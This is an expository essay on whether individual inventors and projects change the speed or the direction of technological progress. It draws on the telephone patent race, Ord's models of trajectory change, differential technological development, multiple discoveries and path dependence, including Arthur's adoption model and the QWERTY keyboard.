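# How much individual researchers and projects shape the direction of technological progress

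## What it means to speed up a technology and to change its direction

The direction of technology is which technologies people develop, in what form and in what order, while its pace is how soon they develop them. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about whether a single discovery, researcher, company or project can change the direction, or can only make the same technologies arrive sooner. The answer affects how much credit an inventor deserves, how much blame someone deserves for building something harmful, and whether it is worth trying to steer technology.

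The telephone is a common example in these arguments. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for it in Washington. On the same day, the lawyer of Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of telegraph equipment, filed a caveat for a very similar device. A caveat notified the Patent Office of an idea that the inventor still meant to develop. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) reports that Bell's filing was the fifth recorded that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, and counts the coincidence as evidence that inventions arrive once the conditions for them are in place. What would have happened if Bell had not filed is a question about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had a given person, project or event been absent.

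*Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) suggests that without Bell, the telephone would have been delayed by more than the few hours between his patent filing and Gray's. Gray saw how to build a telephone in October 1875, when he watched two boys playing with tin cans on a string, but he didn't put the idea on paper for more than three months. He was busy with the multiplex telegraph, a way of sending many messages over one wire, and had told his attorney that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". After the filings, the attorney wrote that Gray could still contest Bell's patent by applying for one himself the next day, but advised against it. Gray's backer, a Philadelphia manufacturer of dental equipment, told him to stick to telegraphy, and Gray dropped the matter. In June 1876 he saw Bell demonstrate a working telephone and still thought its commercial value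 would be limited.

Without Bell, the attorney would have had no reason for caution, but Gray would still have had a low opinion of the telephone. Somebody else clearly had the idea. It is much less clear whether somebody else would have been selling telephones in 1877, as Bell's side was, and the filings aren't enough to determine that.

It is also unclear whether Gray would have produced the same telephone. His caveat described a transmitter in which the voice moved a wire up and down in a liquid. Bell's application mentioned that method too, as an afterthought, but according to Hounshell the first commercial telephones were little more than improved versions of the magnet-and-diaphragm instruments that Bell had built in 1875. Gray had a magnetic receiver of his own and might have reached the same design, or he might have stayed with the liquid transmitter.

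Bell's priority also affected ownership. Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, describes a quarrel in 1879 between Bell, who wanted to rest his case on the patent's four claims about electric current, and his lawyer, who insisted on the fifth, about transmitting speech. The lawyer prevailed, and American courts read the fifth claim as covering every form of telephone, which gave Bell's company a legal monopoly over the industry. Other countries read the patent more narrowly, and Britain's leading electrical journal called the broad reading "a preposterous proposition". Although the United States and Britain had the same invention at nearly the same date, they gave its inventor very different powers over its later development.

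### Date, order and kind

A contribution can change when a technology arrives, the order in which several technologies arrive, or which design prevails when several compete to serve the same purpose.

Suppose a hazardous technology will arrive in year 10 and its safeguard in year 12, and each year of exposure to the hazard without the safeguard carries a 10% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster over those two years is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Bringing the safeguard forward by one year changes its date but not the order in which the two technologies arrive, whereas bringing it forward by three years makes the safeguard arrive first.

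| Change | Hazard arrives | Safeguard arrives | Unprotected years | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 19% |
| Safeguard one year earlier | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 | 10% |
| Safeguard three years earlier | Year 10 | Year 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Hazard three years later | Year 13 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Both one year earlier | Year 9 | Year 11 | 2 | 19% |

Bringing the safeguard forward by three years speeds up only one technology, but it also changes the direction of progress, because direction includes the order in which technologies arrive. The order changes whenever the time gained is longer than the gap between the two arrivals, which is two years here. A speedup too small to change the order can still matter, since gaining one year nearly halves the risk. But speeding up everything equally, as in the last row, changes neither the gap nor the risk.

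By year 13, both technologies exist in every row where disaster has not struck. A historian in year 50 would find the same two inventions in each surviving world and could easily conclude that nobody had influenced the direction of technological progress.

Speeding up one design can change which design people end up using. Suppose the safeguard comes in two rival designs, with A arriving in year 12 and B in year 13. People buy the first one that works, and within six months so many have bought it that no single user would benefit from switching, which economists call lock-in. If no one intervenes, A becomes permanent. If an engineer brings B forward by two years, to year 11, B becomes permanent instead, even though she changed only when it arrived. Without lock-in, those two years would have given B a head start, and users would later have moved to whichever design was better.

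Speeding up a technology can therefore also change its direction. Whether it does depends on what else was about to arrive and on whether people could reverse the result afterwards.

### How much one contribution changed

The example assumed that everyone knows when the safeguard would otherwise have come. In real cases, this is hard to know. Lead time is the time between a contribution and when someone else would have made it. Nobody can observe it, because it depends on what would have happened without the contribution.

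People can observe the catch-up lag, which is the time others take to match a result after somebody has shown it. This lag can understate the lead time, which is how much later others would have reached the result without that demonstration. Suppose that a laboratory demonstrates a device in year 5 and its competitors have their own in year 6. The catch-up lag is one year. But the demonstration showed the competitors that the device was possible, gave them hints about how it worked and helped them raise money. Without it they would have needed until year 9, so the lead time was four years. The catch-up lag can also overstate the lead time, because a patent may keep rivals out of a market for years even if one of them was about to reach the same result. Bell's American patent came close to keeping out a design that Gray had described on the same day Bell applied.

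A person or laboratory is replaceable to the extent that others would do the same work without them. Bell was highly replaceable as the source of the idea for the telephone. By Hounshell's account, he was much less replaceable as someone who kept believing in it when the telegraph experts did not.

Because replaceability comes in degrees, an average lead time can be misleading. Suppose one team finishes the safeguard in year 9, ahead of the hazard due in year 10. Without that team, a second team would have finished either half a year later or three and a half years later, with even odds. The first team changes the order of safeguard and hazard only half the time, because in the other half the second team would also have beaten the hazard. Yet the first team's average lead time is two years, which makes it seem that the safeguard would always have come too late without that team.

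### A curve moved earlier and a curve with a new shape

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord expresses the distinction between timing and direction mathematically. He plots the value of humanity's situation at each time t as a curve v(t), so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. The height of the curve measures value, on whatever theory of value one holds, rather than how advanced technology is.

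Ord defines four idealised ways of changing the curve. An advancement shifts it earlier by a fixed time d, giving v(t + d). A speed-up compresses it in time, giving v(kt) with k a little above 1. If k is 1.01, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain lifts the curve by a fixed amount at every moment, giving v(t) + g. An enhancement multiplies it by a constant factor, giving m × v(t).

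These changes are worth very different amounts. If humanity will end on a fixed date, an advancement of d years is worth roughly d times the difference between the final value and the present value. If the present value is 1 unit a year and the final value is 10 (the numbers are again invented), advancing everything by one year adds 9 units, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a million. A lasting gain of only 0.01 units a year adds 10 units over a thousand years and 10,000 over a million. If the end also comes a year earlier, as it might if some future invention causes it, the advancement removes one year at the present value and adds none at the final value, for a total of minus 1.

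A scientific discovery may make every later year better, but Ord does not count it as a gain if someone else would eventually have made it. The improvement is then temporary, and the discovery is at most an advancement. He applies the same test to speed-ups. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so he thinks any one of these beginnings probably only made agriculture start earlier. The phonetic alphabet appeared once, so it may be a speed-up that would not otherwise have happened.

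Bringing forward a safeguard while leaving the hazard where it was fits none of the four idealised changes. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), calls this differential progress, which means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others instead of advancing everything at once. It can alter the shape of the curve or the length of the future. Suppose that the disaster in the example would end humanity. Putting the safeguard first then raises the chance of survival from 81% to 100%. Ord's simplified treatment of extinction risk counts the future after a catastrophe as worth nothing, so this multiplies the expected value of the whole future by 1/0.81, or about 1.23, the same effect as an enhancement of 23%. Shifting one technology by three years can therefore have an effect that grows with the length of the future, although shifting all progress by three years would not.

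### Changing the order on purpose

The deliberate attempt to do this predates Ord's framework. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) called it differential technological development, which means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but people can still affect how fast different technologies develop, and potentially their sequence. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

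Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the proposal into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development*, which they published two years later as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They would advance three kinds of technology ahead of a risky one: defences against it, technologies that make it safer, and substitutes for it. Their model is the push for low-emission technology to curb climate change. The principle requires that somebody foresee the risk and that somebody be able to change the relative timing of the technologies. They judge that both are sometimes possible, which is probably an appropriately modest claim.

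Funding also cannot produce a safeguard before the technologies it is made from exist. Barnett and colleagues stress this dependence, noting that telescopes required ground lenses and electric light required a way to generate electricity. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Drago accepts that cyberdefence could not have come before the internet, but he denies that cyberattack has to come before cyberdefence, just as nobody needs a bigger arrow to build a bigger shield. Whether he is right depends on the pair of technologies. A vaccine against a particular engineered virus may require a sample of that virus, but better air filters do not.

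### Four answers

Much of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence, where three terms recur. A language model is a program that learns from large quantities of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in this learning. The transformer is a design for neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units with adjustable connections. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, and most current language models are built on it. One can ask when someone else would have found the transformer if it had not appeared that year, what other advances would have come first, and whether a different design would have permanently taken its place.

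There are four main views on whether individual researchers and projects usually change the speed or direction of technological progress. The inevitability thesis is that roughly the same technologies arrive in roughly the same order whoever works on them. Path dependence is the view that the sequence of early events, including small ones, can decide which of several rival technologies wins. The theory of directed technical change is that prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of invention people make. The fourth view is that particular people change what the world discovers, because some find things that nobody else was close to finding.

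Barnett and colleagues run a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. They defend a strong form of the first view, in which people can choose when technologies arrive but have almost no choice about their order or kind. However, they write "roughly the same order", which leaves room for two inventions that arrive a couple of years apart to swap places. Their thesis could therefore be true of a whole century without settling whether a safeguard comes before the hazard.

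## The case that discoveries come when their time is due

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 multiple discoveries, cases in which two or more people or groups independently made the same discovery or invention. They collected the cases, which include the telephone, from histories of science and technology. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

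Some of the people on their list reached the same result within a year of each other, while others lived generations apart.

| Discovery or invention | Credited to | Dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | Galileo, Fabricius, Scheiner, Harriot | 1611 | Under a year |
| Reaping machine | Hussey, McCormick | 1833, 1834 | 1 year |
| Telegraph | Henry, then Morse, Cooke and Wheatstone, Steinheil | 1831, 1837 | 6 years |
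| Sewing machine | Thimonnier, Hunt, Howe | 1830, 1840, 1846 | 16 years |
| Laws of heredity | Mendel, then De Vries, Correns, Tschermak | 1865, 1900 | 35 years |
| A theorem about parallel lines | Saccheri, Lobachevsky | 1733, 1840 | 107 years |

Sunspots are good evidence of a discovery that was due. The telescope was new, four men pointed one at the sun, and astronomy would have lost little if only one of them had done so. The theorem about parallel lines shows only that two people could find the same thing a century apart. The list also pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who worked out the principle of hydrostatics again some eighteen centuries later. Such pairs suggest that somebody else would have made the discovery eventually, but not that it would have come within a decade.

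Most of the entries are also findings about nature or mathematics. Only the last thirteen are practical mechanical inventions, although the telegraph, the telephone and other electrical devices appear elsewhere on the list. Sunspots were there for anybody to see, but a sewing machine can take many forms, so two people who both invented "the sewing machine" may have built quite different things. The dates are uncertain too. The list puts John Napier's logarithms in 1614 and Joost Bürgi's in 1620, while *Progression of the Inevitable*, a popular essay on the same theme, says Bürgi invented them three years before his rivals. Presumably one date refers to publication and the other to the work itself.

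### Merton's reversal

Many people have arrived at the idea that discoveries are inevitable. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) names Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had noticed multiple discoveries and explained them in much the same way.

Two years earlier, Merton had gone further than Ogburn and Thomas, arguing that multiple discoveries are the normal case and that singular discoveries, which only one person makes, are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". In the London Review of Books, the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises this view as saying that singular discoveries are merely forestalled multiples. Once somebody publishes a result, others working towards it usually stop, and historians rarely record their unfinished work. So even if nearly every discoverer had a rival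 close behind, a list of known multiples would be too short to show it.

Merton had some evidence for this. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, for example, remained unknown after his death until other people made them again, a case that *Classics in Historiography of Science* takes from Merton's 1961 paper. Merton also pointed out that scientists keep early work secret, publish too soon and quarrel over who was first, which would be odd if they thought nobody else was close to the same discovery. This behaviour is weaker evidence than the Cavendish case, because even a one-in-ten chance of losing several years' work to a rival would be a good reason to hurry.

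Merton attached conditions to the thesis that people who quote him tend to leave out. A discovery becomes "virtually inevitable", he wrote, when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Historians usually don't know how many people tried to make a discovery and failed. If funders cut the number of researchers to avoid duplication, Merton warned, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for some time.

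The number of teams working on a problem can strongly affect how often it is solved more than once. If each team has a 20% chance of solving it within five years, independently of the others, then with ten teams the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the chance of a multiple discovery, in which two or more succeed, is 62%. With two teams, those chances fall to 36% and 4%, although the problem is just as hard. A field with many multiple discoveries may therefore simply be a crowded one, in which any single researcher is highly replaceable. Its record is little evidence about problems that hardly anyone is working on.

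Merton also thought that a discovery can fail to take hold. Mendel published his laws of heredity in the 1860s, but few people noticed until three others found them again in 1900. When several people make a discovery independently, other scientists are more likely to hear of it, so the later discoverers aren't necessarily superfluous.

Merton did leave a place for genius. He argued that a great scientist does the work of "a considerable array" of lesser ones, and so makes many discoveries sooner than they would eventually have made them between them. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), which uses far more data, supports Merton's core argument but challenges his statistical model of how multiple discoveries occur.

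### From discoveries to the whole of technology

Barnett and colleagues extend the argument from particular discoveries to the course of civilisation, which they compare to a stream running down into a valley. People can dam it for a while, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has four premises, each of which supports a different claim.

One premise is that inventions depend on earlier inventions. This is true, but it leaves much of their order undetermined. If one technology makes four others possible, and none of those four depends on another, they can arrive in 24 different orders.

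Another premise, that technologies appear soon after they become possible, narrows the choice. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through the mixture. Smelters still make the world's aluminium with the Hall–Héroult process. In 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines, von Ohain reportedly in March and Whittle in April.

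Cases like these are the closest history comes to showing a lead time, because the second inventor had learned nothing from the first. Without Héroult, the world would still have had his process in 1886. The lead time does depend on which stage one compares. The two jet engines ran a month apart on the ground, but von Ohain's flew in 1939 and Whittle's in 1941.

Barnett and colleagues also give a recent example, OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips do most of the calculation for such models, that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed in about 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022. This two-year delay is short by historical standards, but long enough for a hazard to arrive before the safeguard against it.

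The GPT-4 example also shows why the delay is hard to measure, since computing power was only one of the things the model needed. To say that a technology came soon after it became possible, one has to date when its last precondition was met, without looking at when the technology arrived. Otherwise one can always explain a late arrival by finding another precondition that was missing. Merton called the conditions for inevitability "still poorly identified", and that is still mostly true.

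The premise about isolated societies doesn't depend on dating preconditions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish civilisation had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on rectangular grids, used money and the number zero, and kept officials to collect taxes and professional armies to fight. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare technology to the eye, which vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) evolved separately, in both cases with a lens, an iris and a retina.

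The comparison with eyes is apt, though perhaps not in the way intended, because octopus and human eyes do the same job but are built differently. An octopus's nerve fibres leave the retina from behind, so it has no blind spot, while a human's run across the front and create one. If technologies converge in that sense, two civilisations may both have writing and still differ about whether to press it into clay or paint it on bamboo, as the essay itself observes.

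The last premise is that humanity cannot renounce a technology that gives those who adopt it a quick and overwhelming advantage. Governments could restrain nuclear power, on this view, because coal, gas and dams do much the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a real exception, but add that it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

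Rulers tried and failed to control printing, textile machines and encryption software after they had been invented. Those failures are good evidence that a state has trouble stopping the spread of something useful. They have little bearing on whether printing had to come before some other invention, or whether a different kind of press might have come first.

### Why competition would make societies converge

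Economic and military competition is the most plausible explanation for why societies whose people want different things would end up with the same technologies. A society that adopts a powerful technology grows richer or wins wars, and its neighbours either copy it or lose ground until somebody conquers them. This can happen even if nobody likes the technology, and a society that rejects it for excellent reasons still loses ground. Barnett and colleagues apply this argument to AI, predicting that any nation that refuses it will fall far behind.

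The mechanism's strength depends heavily on the size of the advantage. In a world of 100 equally large societies, each growing by 1% a year, a society that adopts a technology raising its growth to 2% would need about 466 years to produce more than all the others together, if they never copied it. If the technology raised its growth to 10%, it would need about 54 years. A modest improvement can therefore go unused in most of the world for centuries without being evidence against the mechanism, so the word "quick" is important to the essay's claim.

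Competition has limits even when the advantage is large. It can only select among technologies that somebody has already invented. It also requires contact, since a society can't conquer or copy another it has never met. And when two designs give about the same advantage, competition doesn't favor either one.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, points out that competitors would have conquered a less efficient society in the feudal era, but the Amish still live in the United States with much less technology than their neighbours. It compares such groups to water that has stayed frozen for a million years instead of reaching the ocean. The Amish are perhaps a special case, because they are protected by a powerful state that did adopt modern technology. But their survival shows that competition between states needn't force every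 group within a state to adopt the same technologies.

### The wheel in Mexico

Drago uses the wheel to answer the argument about isolated societies. Barnett and colleagues include it among the things that separate civilisations invented independently. The peoples of Mesoamerica, the region of Mexico and Central America where the Aztecs and Maya lived, put wheels on children's toys but built no carts or wagons, even though the Maya had raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long.

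Historians often attribute the absence of wheeled transport in the pre-Columbian Americas to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago disagrees, because people can push wheelbarrows and pull carts themselves, and the Aztecs already used slaves to carry goods. Further south, the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

Two peoples with no contact both thought of the wheel, which supports Barnett and colleagues. But wheeled transport did not follow soon afterwards, even though the idea, the roads and goods to move all existed, and their view has difficulty explaining this. A defender could say that a cart offers little advantage over a porter on steep or forested ground. That may well be right, but it changes the thesis. A technology would then appear when it is both possible and worth the trouble in a particular place, which varies from place to place.

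Drago gives other cases of long delay. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a primitive analogue computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Both examples count heavily against the idea that technologies arrive promptly and then stay, but not against the idea that they arrive eventually, because people later built complex astronomical machines again and worked out how to make the concrete.

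Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state with a complex bureaucracy. Drago's explanation is that societies there lacked the kind of competition that produced states elsewhere, so they coordinated in other ways. This is a good objection to the claim that every society must pass through the same stages, but not to the claim that competition drives convergence, which predicts this difference. The inevitability thesis seems to survive if it is limited to predicting convergence where rivals press hard on one another, and much less of it elsewhere.

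### Can anything count against the thesis?

A defender can always reply that Drago hasn't waited long enough, since Mexico City does have wheels now. Drago answers that no observation could prove this reply wrong, and that the spread of a technology is not the same as its invention. This is a strong point. When the Spanish arrived with carts, they ended the best natural experiment in history, because nobody could then learn whether the Aztecs would have built their own.

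He makes the same objection to the premise about giving up technologies. The essay begins by claiming that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously once conditions allow, but later claims only that humanity can't forgo those with a decisive advantage. The later claim is empty if every technology that people have declined to develop is counted, for that reason, as not decisive.

The charge is only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues do give reasons that don't depend on the outcome. Anyone can compare the power of a nuclear bomb with that of a conventional one before knowing which countries will build it, and can see that a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other. But they don't say how large or quick an advantage must be. To make the claim testable, they would have to say now which undeveloped technologies are decisive, and wait to see what happens. They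 also allow that people can choose among close substitutes, and Drago cites renewable energy as a case in which people did. That leaves a narrower claim about technologies with large, fast advantages and no close substitute. There may be few of these, but they could include some of the most dangerous technologies.

### What independent discoverers share

A philosophical objection is that multiple discoveries don't show that the discoverers' shared background was inevitable. Hall and Héroult worked on different continents, but they had the same chemistry, the same kinds of electrical equipment and the same reason to want cheap aluminium. Their agreement shows that people with that background were likely to find the process soon. A civilisation with a different chemistry might have been asking different questions.

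The difference grows over a long chain of inventions. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of following in the same way from the one before. Any single step would look close to inevitable to a historian, but the chance that ten steps all go the same way is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Defenders reasonably answer that a missed step usually remains available. If nobody had found the aluminium process in 1886, the ore and the electricity would still have been there in 1896. The effects of missed steps therefore needn't accumulate to keep a technology from ever arriving, though they can accumulate to change which technologies arrive first, because people build on whatever they have in the meantime.

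This objection does not apply to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who shared almost no background. But there are very few such pairs of civilisations, their similarities are mostly in old and basic technologies, and anyone compiling the similarities already knows which ones to look for. These comparisons therefore cannot show that modern technology had to follow its actual sequence, and neither can multiple discoveries, which are plentiful but come from people who share a background.

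The objection does little to show that an individual inventor matters, however, because someone who works within the same background as a hundred competitors is just as replaceable whether or not that background was inevitable.

### Eventually, or in the same order and form

Bostrom has a more cautious version of the thesis, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological effort doesn't effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order. It also concerns capabilities rather than designs, so telephones with liquid transmitters would satisfy it as well as telephones with magnets and diaphragms.

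Nearly everything in Drago's reply is compatible with this weak claim that a technology comes eventually. Long delays don't refute it, and neither do lost inventions that people later recover. The claim is consistent with almost any order of events, which makes it hard to refute but also limits its use.

Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on the strong claim, which also covers the order and form of discoveries, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Multiple discoveries support it over short periods and in crowded fields, where the next step is obvious to many people at once. Over longer periods, the Greek computer and the Mexican wheel suggest that the order can vary by centuries.

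How something happens can matter even when it was going to happen anyway. *Water Above the Ocean* compares the former British colonies, which its author thinks were all going to become independent eventually. America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia slowly and peacefully, and India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and millions of people displaced. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

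The strong claim about the form a technology takes depends on a problem having only one efficient solution. Aluminium smelting may be such a case, since Hall and Héroult reached the same process and industry has used it ever since. When two designs work about equally well, neither the dependence of inventions on one another nor competition between societies determines which one people adopt.

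## The case that small early events can decide which technology wins

When two designs are about equally good, the one that gets ahead early may win permanently. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this idea mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the Economic Journal published a version in 1989.

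Arthur starts by observing that many technologies have increasing returns to adoption, which means they become more attractive as more people adopt them. Engineers learn from machines in use and improve the next ones, and a standard is worth more to each user when others share it. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because builders use the best dam sites first. Each further dam costs more, so other sources of electricity keep a share of the market.

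His simplest example is an island where cars arrive all at once and the drivers don't care which side of the road they use. Some start on the left and some on the right. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and something as small as a dog running into the road may determine which side that is. Knowing the drivers' preferences would not have helped anyone predict the result.

### A race between two technologies

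Suppose two new technologies, A and B, are replacing an obsolete one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each choice is permanent. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order. Before anyone has adopted either technology, each person values their favourite 4 points above the other (the numbers are invented). Each person who adopts a technology then raises its value by 0.1 points for everyone.

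If A leads by 30 adopters, the lead is worth 3 points, so someone who prefers B by 4 points still chooses B. At a lead of 40, the two are worth the same to that person, who is assumed to stay with B. At 41, A is worth slightly more even to people who prefer B, so they choose A too. Each new adopter then extends A's lead, and nobody chooses B again.

Until that point, the lead is a random walk. It rises by one whenever someone who prefers A arrives and falls by one whenever someone who prefers B does, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. It must eventually reach either plus 41, where A has won, or minus 41, where B has. If A's lead is currently d, its chance of winning is (d + 41)/82, so from an even start each technology wins half the time. *First Step Analysis* derives the standard formula for the length of a fair walk, which gives an average of 41 × 41, or 1,681, adoptions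 for this race.

Suppose somebody gives A a head start of one adopter. A's chance of winning rises to 42/82, or 51%. A head start of ten adopters raises it to 51/82, or 62%, and a head start of 41 makes A certain to win. These effects depend heavily on how much each adopter adds to a technology's value.

| Points added by each adopter | Lead that ends the race | Average length of race | Chance with one free adopter | Chance with ten |
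|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 adoptions | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 41 | 1,681 adoptions | 51% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 401 | 160,801 adoptions | 50.1% | 51% |

In the middle row, an extra adopter raises a technology's chance of winning by about 1.2 percentage points, whether they come tenth or eight-hundredth, as long as neither technology has already won. No ordinary adopter decides the result. A government ministry that orders ten machines of type A before anyone else has chosen has much more influence, and a manufacturer that gives away 41 at that stage guarantees that A wins.

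Timing matters because the winning technology's lead keeps growing. Ten extra adopters before the race would have given B a 62% chance of winning. Suppose instead that A has won and another 1,000 people have chosen it, so that its lead is 1,041. A supporter of B would then have to provide 1,001 extra adopters before any ordinary person chose B again, and 1,041 to make the contest even.

### How even the contest has to be

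These results assume that exactly half the people prefer each technology. Arthur notes that the walk drifts if the groups are unequal, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for that case. With the numbers used here, A's chance from an even start is 1/(1 + r⁴¹), where r is the number of people who prefer B divided by the number who prefer A.

A wins 84% of the time if 51% of people prefer it, and more than 99.9% of the time if 55% do. In the 55% case, giving B ten free adopters raises its chance of winning only from about 0.03% to 0.2%. In a race of this length, a small early event therefore has much influence only when people are almost evenly split between the two technologies.

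This limit protects technologies that are visibly better from the start, but not those that would become better with use. Arthur considered this possibility too, and the economic historian Douglas Puffert sets out a numerical example in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 points at the outset and gains 1 point for every ten adopters. Technology B starts at only 4 points but gains 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 points, while B would have been worth 31 with as many adoptions.

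In that case, the result doesn't depend on chance, because the worse technology wins every time if everybody chooses only by what is best today. Somebody who could see further ahead and pay for early adoptions of B would greatly influence the outcome.

Arthur thought the petrol car might be a real example. Steam, petrol and electric motors all competed to power cars in the 1890s. Petrol seems to have pulled ahead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Arthur cites later engineering studies suggesting that steam could have matched petrol if manufacturers had developed it as much, but he is cautious about such claims. His caution is justified, because design studies are much weaker evidence than decades of building steam cars would have been.

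### The typewriter keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the case that made path dependence famous. The economic historian Paul David told its story in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, was by David's count the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter. In his machine, metal bars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see the print. If a bar jammed near the paper, every later keystroke printed the same letter again, and the typist found out only by lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years working on the machine's defects and rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms manufacturer Remington took over production, and its mechanics finished the layout. One of their changes moved the R into the top row so that a salesman could quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that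 row.

Remington's lead was small at the beginning of the 1880s, when there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival inventors were already building typewriters that didn't have the jamming problem, and some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main manufacturers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

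David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. It created three conditions for lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness means that parts of a system have to match. A typewriter was useful to an office only if its keys were where the typist's fingers expected them.
- Economies of scale made each keyboard cheaper to use as it spread. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew QWERTY, and typists learned it because employers had the machines.
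- Investment was nearly irreversible. Manufacturers could cheaply change the keys on a new machine, but a typist couldn't cheaply relearn how to type, so the machines adapted to the typists.

David compares this process to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, red's expected long-run share rises from a half to two thirds. If the urn already holds 50 of each, adding one red ball raises red's expected share only to 50.5%. The earliest choices therefore count for much more than later ones, unlike in Arthur's race, where every adopter counts equally until the race is over. Both colours can keep a share of this simple urn indefinitely, but with stronger feedback one colour's share eventually approaches 100%.

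Expectations can speed this up. If buyers think one keyboard is going to win, they have a reason to choose it, and their choices help it win. David thought expectations might have turned QWERTY's very small lead into a decisive one.

On this account, Sholes, a few mechanics at Remington and some typing teachers strongly influenced how people type more than a century later, though none of them was trying to set a world standard.

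### Is QWERTY worse?

David also argued that the world had standardised on the wrong keyboard. In 1932 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a layout designed for speed. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on the Dvorak layout gained enough speed to cover the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in a 1990 article. Lewin (2001) recounts their findings sympathetically in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. Dvorak's own comparisons used students of different ages and abilities and had no control group. The Navy's 1944 study left out some of the data on the QWERTY typists. Dvorak was then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and Liebowitz and Margolis suspected that he had helped run the trial. He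 held the patent, so he stood to gain from a favorable result, and the Carnegie Commission had already paid him at least $130,000 for earlier studies.

A better-controlled study by Earle Strong for the US General Services Administration in 1956 found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would never repay its cost. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that Strong's study has faults too. According to Puffert, later ergonomic research that they cite puts Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

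The ten-day figure is also hard to believe because, if retraining paid for itself that quickly, an employer would profit from retraining any typist who stayed for a month. That weakens David's explanation that employers have little incentive to pay for skills workers can take to another job. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had never found it worthwhile to switch. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David called this test circular because it assumes that markets correct their own failures. His reply is fair for standards in general, since one company can't change what everybody else uses, but it is much less convincing for a company that could retrain its own typists and be in profit two weeks later.

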